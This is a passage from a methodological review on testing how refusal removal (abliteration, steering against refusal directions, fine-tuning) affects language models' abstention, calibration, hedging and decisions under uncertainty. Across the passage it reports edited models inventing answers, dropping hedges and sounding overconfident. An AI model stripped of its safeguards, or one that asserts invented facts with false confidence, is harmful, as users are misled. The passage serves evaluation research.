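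The result also depends on whether the tester trains a new probe for the edited model. Applying a probe trained on the original model shows whether the same signal is still in the same place. A new probe can find the information even if it has moved, including to places the rest of the model no longer uses. If the old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the information is still there, but the model may have lost its usual way of using it.

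Steering gives stronger evidence than either. If pushing the edited model's activations towards "true" restores the original model's answers, and pushing them in random directions does not, then the model can still use the signal. Without this experiment, it is safer to say that the truth can still be read from the model's activations than that the model knows the truth and withholds it.

### False assertions with and without hedges

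A model can make more false assertions without hedging less. In the nursery tune example, the original model's answer is that the composer is unrecorded, while the edited model's answer names one. Neither contains a hedge, so a tester who counts hedging words would find no difference between them. The edited model's answer about UFOs does contain a hedge about the lack of proof, but it still goes along with the false premise.

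An answer can become a false assertion in at least two ways. The model can invent a claim that it didn't make before, as it did with the composer, or it can drop the hedge from a false claim, so that "gum may take seven years to digest" becomes "gum takes seven years to digest". Only the second is a loss of hedging, and it won't show up in the count if the judge ignores hedges and marks both versions false.

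The remedy is to record, for each false claim, whether the original model also made it and whether either model hedged it. Only 115 of Qwen's answers turned false, so one person could sort them by hand.

TruthfulQA can't show how an edit affects abstention, because nearly all its questions have a known answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to all of them would make no false assertions. Testing abstention requires questions for which "I don't know" is the right reply.

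### Questions that call for abstention

Invented answers do harm because people believe them. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond when an AI declines, cites an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions. Users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

AbstentionBench, a test from Kirichenko and colleagues, draws on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers and outdated information. Pairing each such question with a similar answerable one helps show what an edit has changed. In the table, the first two pairs come from Itai and colleagues and the others are invented.

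| Problem | Question | Good response | Answerable twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | Asks which version, or dates each one | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Invented entity | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Doesn't recognize the novel | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| False premise | Why does swallowed gum take seven years to digest? | Points out that it doesn't | Why can't the body fully digest gum? |
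| Unknown answer | On what day will this dog die? | Explains that nobody can know | How long do dogs usually live? |

Before using an invented name, the tester has to search for it to make sure that no real book or person has it. A model asked about *Casino Royale* can answer well without abstaining by giving the dates of both the 1967 and the 2006 films, so the grading instructions have to cover that case. When a question has a false premise, the model should correct the premise rather than say "I don't know."

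False premises deserve special attention after refusal removal, because a more compliant model may accept whatever the question assumes. Single examples aren't enough to show this. The edited Llama 3 8B accepted the premise about UFOs, but when Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it answered that there is none and explained how we know the Earth is round.

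Subjective questions need a separate score because a model that declines to name the best political party is being neutral, which is different from not knowing. Someone can deliberately reduce neutrality without intending to change how the model admits ignorance, as the edit against neutrality hedging showed.

The original model must also abstain often enough for a loss to be visible. If it already answers 90% of the unanswerable questions, an edit can't make it much worse, and a small change would prove little. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a small model to abstain and explain what was missing, found that larger models and those with more reinforcement learning weren't consistently better at this. A pilot on the original model will show whether it abstains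 often enough.

The system prompt matters more here than in most tests. The default prompt for Llama 2 includes instructions to explain when a question makes no sense, and not to share false information when the model doesn't know the answer. People often run edited models without the default prompt because it also contains the safety rules. If the tester leaves it out for the edited model only, the comparison will measure the effect of the missing instructions as well as the effect of the edit.

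### Scoring answers, errors and abstentions

A model could score well on unanswerable questions by never answering anything, so that score alone isn't enough. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* cites a result from another benchmark, HalluLens, in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but declined 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. An edit that made such a model more willing to answer could improve it.

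Itai and colleagues therefore report two rates. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. For the answerable questions, the tester should also separate right answers from wrong ones. Here are invented results for 200 matched pairs.

| | Original model | Edited model |
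|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right | 130 | 142 |
| Answerable, wrong | 30 | 48 |
| Answerable, abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 140 | 90 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 60 | 110 |

Accuracy on the answerable questions rises from 65% to 71%, so the edited model would score higher on an ordinary benchmark. But if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong or invented answer loses one, the original scores 130 − 30 − 60 = 40 and the edited model scores 142 − 48 − 110 = −16.

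Neither score shows whether the edited model has lost its ability to recognize unanswerable questions or has only become more willing to answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate these. It assumes that every question produces some level of doubt in the model, and that the model abstains when the doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the typical doubt on unanswerable and on answerable questions is

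*d*′ = *z*(abstention rate) − *z*(over-abstention rate)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The original's rates are 70% and 20%, which gives *d*′ = 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.37. The edited model's rates are 45% and 5%, which gives *d*′ = −0.13 + 1.64 = 1.52. By this measure, the edited model distinguishes the two kinds of question at least as well as the original. It has only raised its threshold, so an instruction to abstain more often might undo the harm.

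Suppose another edit also lowers the abstention rate to 45% but leaves over-abstention at 20%. Its *d*′ is only 0.72, about half the original's. This edit has damaged the model's ability to recognize what it can't answer, so instructing the model to abstain more would produce many needless abstentions. Testing only unanswerable questions wouldn't distinguish the two edits, because both give an abstention rate of 45%.

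The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, which may not fit a language model, and it fails when a rate is 0% or 100%. A tester who can vary the threshold, for example by using several instructions that ask for more or less caution, can plot the two rates against each other and compare the models without that assumption.

Deciding what counts as an abstention is the hardest part of the grading. *SEAT* (2025), which presents a method for teaching models new facts without losing their abstentions, warns that searching for set phrases may not separate real admissions of ignorance from generic refusals and vague speculation. Its human graders instead judged, yes or no, whether each response clearly communicated a lack of knowledge and whether it engaged with the question. Partial guesses and vague hedging failed the first test. "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" passed, while a bare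 "I don't know" was less welcome because it could follow any question.

*SEAT* averages the two judgements, but reporting them separately is better for an edited model. If the edit removes only stock replies, total abstentions will fall while the specific ones remain, and users will lose little. The tester also needs separate categories for refusals based on harm or policy and for responses that never finish.

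### Abstention after refusal removal

The most direct test so far is the steering experiment by Itai and colleagues, which used 128 matched pairs for each kind of question and three responses to every question. Steering Qwen3-4B away from safety refusals also made it abstain less on ambiguous questions and questions about invented entities.

In one example, the model is asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. Before steering, the model writes in its chain of thought that it doesn't recall her, and its answer expresses uncertainty. After steering, it describes her in its chain of thought as one of the main characters and answers with the name of an actress who doesn't exist. Steering therefore changed the written reasoning as well as the final answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, by contrast, models registered that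 a problem had no solution but answered anyway. This is only one example, though, and a written chain of thought isn't a reliable record of what a model represents internally.

Steering against either the safety direction or the missing-knowledge direction changed how often the model abstained on the other two kinds of question. Steering against the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about invented entities but hardly affected its safety refusals. The directions overlapped only modestly, with a cosine similarity of 0.19 between safety and missing knowledge and 0.09 between safety and ambiguity.

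Itai and colleagues warn that removing abstention could produce a model that confidently invents answers. Their experiment can't show how often that happens, because the judge recorded whether the model abstained but not whether its answers were correct. The original model also rarely abstained on answerable questions, so steering had little room to reduce needless abstentions. Without a clear change in that rate, it is hard to tell whether steering raised the model's threshold for abstaining or damaged its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

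Joad and colleagues came closer to abliteration, since they deleted a safety direction instead of steering against it. By their count, their models still declined 30 to 50% of non-safety requests. The true share could be higher, because the researchers counted refusals with WildGuard, a classifier built for safety, which may not recognize a reply such as "How much does the dog weigh?" as declining to answer.

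Some evidence suggests that a model can lose its safety refusals and still be able to decline. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, when the prompt instructs the model to refuse everything. Deleting a single direction suppressed the safety refusals in both models tested, but it didn't reliably suppress the instructed refusals. Deleting up to five directions built specifically for the instructed refusals didn't reliably suppress them either.

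So the general ability to decline seems to be spread more widely than safety refusal. But a model told to refuse still has an answer, and Wang and colleagues didn't test questions that the model couldn't answer. An edited model might still decline when told to but no longer decline on its own when it doesn't know the answer.

None of these experiments compares an abliterated model with its original on matched answerable and unanswerable questions while counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. So although false assertions rose in Qwen and Llama, there is no comparable result yet for abstention.

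A result for one way of removing refusals may not hold for the others. Arditi and colleagues applied abliteration, fine-tuning and steering to Llama 3 8B and measured its perplexity on harmless text written by the original model. Perplexity rose from 1.22 to 1.24 after abliteration, 1.31 after fine-tuning and 1.55 under steering. Steering disturbed ordinary answers the most, probably because it shifts activations on harmless prompts as much as on harmful ones. This wider disturbance could partly explain the lost abstentions in the experiment by Itai's group, although random directions had no such effect. Abliteration might therefore remove fewer abstentions than steering does, but perplexity does not measure abstention.

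## Testing stated confidence and hedging language

An edited model can give the same answers as the original and still mislead people by sounding more confident. Testers can check for this by asking both models to rate their confidence numerically or by measuring hedging in their ordinary prose. Both methods require questions with known answers, because expressed doubt helps readers only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones.

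### Asking for a number

The tester asks a factual question and tells the model to add the probability that its answer is right. The original and edited models need the same instruction at the same point in the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer supplied by the user. If the tester asks the original model for its confidence within the reply, but pastes the edited model's answer into a new conversation as a user's suggestion, the edited model could report lower confidence because of how the answer was presented rather than because of the edit.

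Some replies won't contain a number. The tester should count these for each model, because a model that leaves out the number mainly when it is unsure will look more confident than it is.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose the original and edited models both get the same 75 of 100 questions right. The original gives a confidence of 0.9 for 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 0.6 for the other 50, 30 of them right. The edited model gives 0.9 for every answer.

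Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence lies from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bands:

ECE = Σ (answers in band/all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The original model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence and 60% of those it gives with 0.6, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The edited model's answers all fall in one confidence band, with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its ECE is 0.15.

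The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the original, it is

(45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.165

and for the edited model it is

(75 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.21

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Here there are 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs. In the original, the right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 of them, and 825 are ties, so

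AUROC = (900 + 825/2)/1,875 = 0.70

In the edited model every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

No single score is enough, as two more imaginary edits show. All four models in the table get the same 75 answers right.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 on 50 answers, 0.6 on 50 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Edited: 0.9 on every answer | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
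| Edited: 0.75 on every answer | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Edited: 0.95 where the original gave 0.9, and 0.85 where it gave 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.198 | 0.70 |

The model that always gives 0.75 has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is no better than guessing. The model that gives 0.95 and 0.85 is overconfident but still ranks its answers as well as the original does. Someone who knew it was overconfident could convert its 0.85 back to 0.6 without losing any information, but no conversion can separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives them all the same number.

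Correcting stated confidence in this way works on real models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.16 to 0.27. It fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 after the researchers used a separate set of questions to fit a conversion from stated confidence to accuracy. Trying the same method on an edited model would show how much of its overconfidence comes from inflated numbers. It wouldn't protect users, who see the model's uncorrected numbers.

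Models also state almost constant confidence in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the almost constant confidence that a model stated when answering questions about images with a confidence measure taken from inside the model. On clear images, both matched accuracy about equally well on a calibration chart, but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and internal confidence 0.92. A tester who reported only ECE would have missed nearly all of this difference.

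ECE is also biased upward in small tests, because chance shifts the measured accuracy in each band away from its true value and ECE counts every difference as error. If the original model in the example were perfectly calibrated, its measured ECE would still average about 0.045 on a fresh set of 100 questions and about 0.009 on 2,500. The Brier score doesn't have this bias, and because it is an average over questions, the tester can compare the two models question by question. For ECE and AUROC, the paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference between the models.

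The test also needs a rule for scoring abstentions. Tao and colleagues exclude them from ECE and treat them as zero confidence in AUROC. Under that rule, if the edited model stops abstaining, its ECE includes the hardest questions, while the original model's ECE still excludes them. Calculating ECE again on only the questions that both models answered shows whether the edited model has also become overconfident about those questions.

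### Measuring hedges in prose

Users seldom ask for a confidence score, so the tester also needs to measure how much doubt ordinary answers express. The simplest tool is a word list. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built one from the answers of nine chat models available in 2023. They noted expressions of doubt and certainty, wrote search patterns to find them, and checked random samples of 100 by hand, reaching an accuracy of over 90% after six rounds. The final list had 105 expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 of certainty, such as "I'm certain".

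Zhou's group warns that the list may need adapting for other material, and this applies to an edited model's answers. If removing refusals makes a model's tone blunter, "I cannot be certain" might become "no idea, honestly". A researcher whose list came only from the original model's answers would miss the new phrase and wrongly conclude that the edited model expresses less doubt. It is safer to build the list from a mixture of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

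The list also has to count an answer that expresses neither confidence nor doubt as confident, because readers treat it that way. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty. They chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the AI expressed doubt. An edit that removes "I'm not sure, but" therefore has much the same effect on readers as one that adds "I'm certain".

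Human ratings can capture the difference in confidence between "very likely" and "this is a wild guess", which a word list can't. Tao's group collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident various sentences sound and trained a small model to predict them. The small model's typical error was about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when the researchers simply asked it for a rating. The small model's real error is probably larger, because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average and tested it only on sentences that still had at least three ratings, which favours sentences on which people agree.

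Readers often disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. Tao and colleagues suggest that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one reader and 70% to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the average confidence readers perceive in an answer and how closely they agree. Its score is highest for wrong answers that all readers see as confident. In one comparison, these answers averaged 2.93, while wrong answers that readers interpreted very differently averaged 0.49. Editing a model to remove refusals could make vague hedges more common without changing the average perceived confidence, and a single number per sentence wouldn't show that change.

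### Whether hedges match the model's own doubt

A hedge can also be honest or dishonest about the model's own state, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives a different year each time someone asks when a museum opened, it shouldn't state any of them flatly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score called faithfulness:

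faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

The average covers all the claims in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to a claim, judging only by its wording. To measure consistency, the tester asks the same question 20 more times and finds the share of answers that don't contradict the claim.

Suppose the original model is asked when a museum opened and answers, "I think it opened in 1884," which a judge rates at 0.6 for decisiveness. Of 20 further answers, 12 also give 1884 and 8 give other years, so consistency is 0.6. The two scores match, so faithfulness is 1. The edited model answers, "It opened in 1884," with a decisiveness of 1. If its further answers vary just as much, its faithfulness is only 0.6. But if it gives 1884 all 20 times, its faithfulness is 1, even if the museum opened in 1890. The edited model's consistency has to come from fresh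 samples, because the edit may have changed how much its answers vary.

Averaging this score over many questions can be misleading. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness equals its consistency. If an edit raised its average consistency from 0.8 to 0.9, its average faithfulness would rise by the same amount, even though it still never hedged. Yona's group corrects for this by sorting answers into ten bands of consistency and giving each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, as does one that hedges at random.

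*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the corrected score to 16 models and ten sets of questions. It also tested how well language models judge decisiveness. Ratings from the best combination of judge and instructions had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings on short answers and 0.68 on longer texts. The scoring method from Yona and colleagues' earlier study reached only 0.21 on the same short answers, although they had found good agreement in their own check. A tester should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings on answers from both the original and the edited model before relying on the judge.

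Faithfulness can't replace calibration. Liu's group correlated each model's faithfulness with its ECE and Brier score, and about half of the correlations were below 0.25 in magnitude. Among the Tulu 3 models, which the researchers included to compare stages of chat training, the correlations were positive, from 0.30 to 0.66, meaning that these models tended to be more faithful under the conditions in which they were less well calibrated.

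### How unedited models perform

Models express uncertainty poorly even before their refusals are removed. Tao's group tested a range of models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared abstention rates. They scored the models' stated confidence numbers, the hedging in their answers to plain questions, and the hedging in their answers when the prompt also told them to hedge if uncertain. Each cell gives ECE first and AUROC second.

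| Model | Stated number | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.43 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 |

All five models came out in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The very high ECE values partly reflect how hard SimpleQA is. A model that answers every question without hedging and gets 30% right has an ECE of about 0.7. GPT-5 mini's hedges had an ECE of 0.25 on NQ-Open, an easier set, compared with 0.48 on SimpleQA.

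The AUROC values matter more for testing an edit. With plain questions, the hedges of four of the five models were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. An edit can't lower that performance much, so a test on plain questions might find no loss even if the edit had destroyed the model's ability to hedge well. Telling both the original and edited models to hedge when uncertain makes the original's hedges more informative, so the test can detect a loss.

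Faithfulness scores have the same problem. The five GPT and Gemini models in the study by Yona's group scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on plain questions, barely above the 0.5 that a model would score if it never hedged. In the larger study, averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several instructions for each set of questions. The higher figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best instruction after seeing the results. Liu and colleagues also wrote longer prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence, which raised faithfulness by up to 61%. A tester could use one of these prompts to get a higher baseline score from the original model.

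Some of the difficulty lies in choosing words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of probability estimates for events such as floods and drug reactions. The models had to pick a description from a fixed list that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same words for the same input, but often used a stronger word for a lower probability than for a higher one. The problem remained even when the models were given the summary figures and had nothing to calculate.

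A test of refusal removal would also benefit from asking the original and edited models to put stated probabilities into words, since this doesn't depend on what the models know. If the original describes a 60% chance of flooding as "likely" and the edited model describes it as "very likely", the edit has changed how the model uses words. If both choose the same words but the edited model hedges less on factual questions, something else must have changed, such as how the model judges its own answers or whether it mentions doubt at all.

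### Fewer hedges and worse hedges

To tell whether an edit has made hedges less common or less informative, the tester should calculate the hedge rate separately for right and wrong answers. In the running example, suppose the original model hedges the 50 answers to which it would give a confidence of 0.6, which include 30 of its 75 right answers and 20 of its 25 wrong ones. The table compares it with three possible edited versions that give the same answers. Here *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory, measures how well hedges separate wrong answers from right ones.

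| Model | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Unhedged answers that are wrong | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (50 hedges) | 40% | 80% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Fewer hedges (30) | 20% | 60% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Fewer and worse hedges (30) | 29% | 32% | 24% | 0.1 |
| Same number, worse hedges (50) | 51% | 48% | 26% | −0.1 |

The model with fewer hedges expresses doubt less readily, but its doubt tracks its errors as well as before. Instructing it to hedge more might restore the original's behaviour. In the version with fewer and worse hedges, a hedge is almost useless for telling whether an answer is right, and about one in four unhedged answers is false. Counting hedging words would show no change in the version that still has 50 hedges.

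Zhou and colleagues told models to express their certainty when answering multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were right in 32% of the answers they hedged and 53% of those they claimed to be certain about. The hedges were informative, but readers could not safely trust the confident answers because nearly half of them were wrong.

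If the edit changes some of the answers, the tester should also report separate hedge rates for the questions both models got right and the questions both got wrong. Otherwise the rates could shift just because different questions ended up in each group. A real test needs several hundred wrong answers, because a hedge rate of 60% based on only 25 has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

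Lost hedges may do more lasting harm than needless ones. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI partner. In the first 20 rounds, the partner was confidently wrong five times for one group and needlessly unsure five times for another. Its hedges were accurate in all the remaining rounds. In those later rounds, people who had played with the unsure partner made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for people who had played with the overconfident one. Each group had just 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

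### Errors in counting and grading

A word list for measuring hedging can count words that don't express doubt. "Although", "despite" and "but" concede a point without making the main claim less certain, as in "Although diabetes also causes thirst, it's the prednisone." Including such words reversed the result for Gemma in Fafuła's study. The tester should count these words separately from uncertainty words and read some of the matches in context.

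Answer length can distort measures of hedging in either direction. One hedge in a 20-word answer is a rate of 5 per 100 words. If the edited model keeps that hedge and adds four words of explanation, the rate falls to 4.2, although the reader gets the same warning. Both of Fafuła's abliterated models wrote longer self-critiques than their originals, by about 4 words in one case and 7 in the other. Longer answers can also raise the share of answers with at least one hedge, because they have more room for one. The best method is to list the claims in each answer and record whether a hedge applies to each.

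Standard disclaimers can also distort a count of hedges. If the original model ends every answer about medicine with "I may be wrong, so please consult a vet" and the edited model doesn't, the count will fall sharply. But a sentence that appears under every answer can't help the animal's owner decide which answers to doubt. To measure how much of the drop comes from disclaimers, the tester can find wording that recurs almost unchanged across many answers, remove it from both models' output, and count again.

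The judge that grades the answers can also be biased against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers that people had already marked right or wrong, added hedges without changing the content, and asked five language models to grade them against a reference answer. The table shows the share of GPT-4's right answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
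|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and larger models were generally less affected. The hedges barely changed human graders' accuracy, which was 87.3% without them and 87.0% with them.

This bias would favour an edited model that hedges less. In the running example, both models give 75 right answers, but the original hedges 50 of its 100 answers and the edited model might hedge none. GPT-4o also accepted some wrong answers, 17.9% of those without a hedge and 11.4% of those with one. At these rates, it would mark about 67 of the original's answers as right and about 74 of the edited model's. Accuracy would appear to rise by 7 points, although the edit had only removed hedges.

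Using GPT-4o as the judge would also make the original model's hedges look more informative than they are. The model's hedged answers are right 60% of the time and its unhedged answers 90%, but GPT-4o would mark only about 49% and 85% as right. The gap would grow from 30 points to about 36, so losing the hedges would look more harmful than it is.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may perform better. A tester can check a judge by adding "I'm not sure, but" to 100 answers known to be right and counting how many verdicts change. Splitting the grading into two steps is safer still. One step extracts the bare answer, such as "1884", and grades it without the surrounding words. The other rates how confident the full answer sounds, with no information about whether it is right.

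### Could removing refusals improve calibration?

Chat training seems to damage calibration, so an edit that undoes part of that training might repair some of the damage. The examples so far have assumed that the original model is better calibrated than the edited one.

The best-known evidence is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites for the finding that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before chat training and less so afterwards, even when accuracy improves. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were less well calibrated than their earlier versions in every language tested. In languages missing from the training data, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

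Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of chat training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model they examined gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones an average of −1.86. Models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty before this stage, but expressed certainty more often afterwards.

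Further training can partly correct poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored much of the calibration of Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples showed correct answers and the model assessing its own answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B at first gave high confidence to right answers and to many wrong ones. After training aimed at calibration, it gave many of the wrong answers low confidence, and the quality of its answers didn't suffer.

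These results show that changing a chat model can improve its calibration, but both groups trained for that purpose. Refusal removal has a different target, and no evidence yet links the refusal direction to a learned preference for confident wording. Even undoing chat training might not improve hedging. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B expressed their uncertainty in words slightly more faithfully after chat training, with scores rising from 0.45 to 0.51 and from 0.47 to 0.52, respectively. Training may therefore affect the calibration of a model's probabilities and the faithfulness of its wording in opposite ways.

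A fair test has to allow for calibration getting better as well as worse. If the tester removed refusals by fine-tuning, the test also needs a control, because fine-tuning could change calibration regardless of its effect on refusals. One option is to fine-tune the original model in the same way on similar examples that leave its refusals in place.

No known study reports ECE, Brier scores or AUROC before and after refusal removal, though one may exist. Fafuła's study comes closest, reporting average stated confidence for two models and their abliterated versions. None of the models predicted share prices better than a coin toss, so the changes in average confidence give a rough estimate of how the gap between confidence and accuracy changed. Abliteration raised Qwen's average confidence by 0.109, and nearly all of its stated values were already above 0.6, so the gap probably widened by about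 0.1. Gemma's average confidence fell by only 0.008, which would have narrowed the gap very slightly. A task on which models do no better than chance can't show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, so the effect of refusal removal on AUROC remains unknown.

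## Testing doubt in judgement and decision tasks

The questions in the earlier tests either have an answer that the model might know or have no answer. But people also use models to help with decisions they have to make before they have all the facts. If a dog has swallowed something and the X-ray is unclear, a vet still has to choose between operating tonight and waiting until morning. Removing refusals could make a model's advice bolder in such cases without changing its answers to factual questions, so a test of expressed doubt should include tasks in which the model has to choose based on weak evidence.

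### Stated and enacted uncertainty

In a decision task, a model can show doubt in its words, in a number or in its choice. For example, it might write that a dog possibly has an obstruction, put the chance at 60%, and recommend a second X-ray before surgery. The words and the number are stated uncertainty, and the recommendation is enacted uncertainty, meaning doubt shown in what the model does. A model also enacts doubt when it places a small bet, hands the decision to someone else, or chooses differently when asked the same question again.

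A model's wording and its choices can show different levels of doubt. Five runs on the same veterinary X-ray might all contain the sentence "This is clearly an obstruction", while three recommend surgery and two recommend waiting. An edit that removes doubt only from the wording misleads a vet who reads the explanation. Removing doubt only from the choice matters most when software acts on the choice and nobody reads the explanation.

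Original models don't keep the three fully consistent either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Each model was asked for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, so that the number couldn't influence the choice, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

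The main check is whether a model's choice helps predict the patient's condition beyond the probability it gives. For example, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 turn out to have it. The probability is perfectly calibrated. But if the model diagnosed the disease in 20 of the patients, and 12 of those 20 had it compared with 18 of the other 80, its choices partly separated the sick from the healthy when its probability did not. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this check. Knowing the choice reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models, although the margin of error included zero for two of those others.

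A second check tested whether a model becomes more willing to diagnose as its stated probability rises. This pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, inconclusive in six, and did not hold in one, Llama on feverish children.

The gap between statement and choice seems to be wider in weaker models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They tried to predict a model's answers to some prompts from its answers to the others, assuming the model held a single hidden belief about each case. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. People can remove refusals only from models whose weights are public, and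 many of these are small, so the tester needs to know how far the original model's words, numbers and choices disagree before refusals are removed.

### Weekly guesses about Polish shares

Fafuła's July 2026 study applies a test of this kind to refusal removal. The models predicted whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over a week. Fafuła kept fixed the analysts' briefs and debate transcripts that an existing pipeline had produced about the shares, so that only the model making the final decision differed. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each made every decision five times over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

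Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable. Fafuła considers this an advantage because, if no model can do better through skill, a stable difference between two models must come from their tendencies.

| Measure | Gemma, edited against original | Qwen, edited against original | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that a share will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Registered in advance |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-critique | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 | Exploratory |
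| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Agreement among repeated calls | About the same | About the same | Exploratory |

The rise in optimism is the best supported of these results. The increase was 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen when the market fell, and 13.8 and 5.9 points when the market rose. It appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. A rising market therefore can't explain it, especially since both models in each pair read the same evidence. But "this share will rise" is no more certain a statement than "this share will fall", so the one result that Fafuła predicted in advance shows a shift towards optimistic forecasts but doesn't measure hedging.

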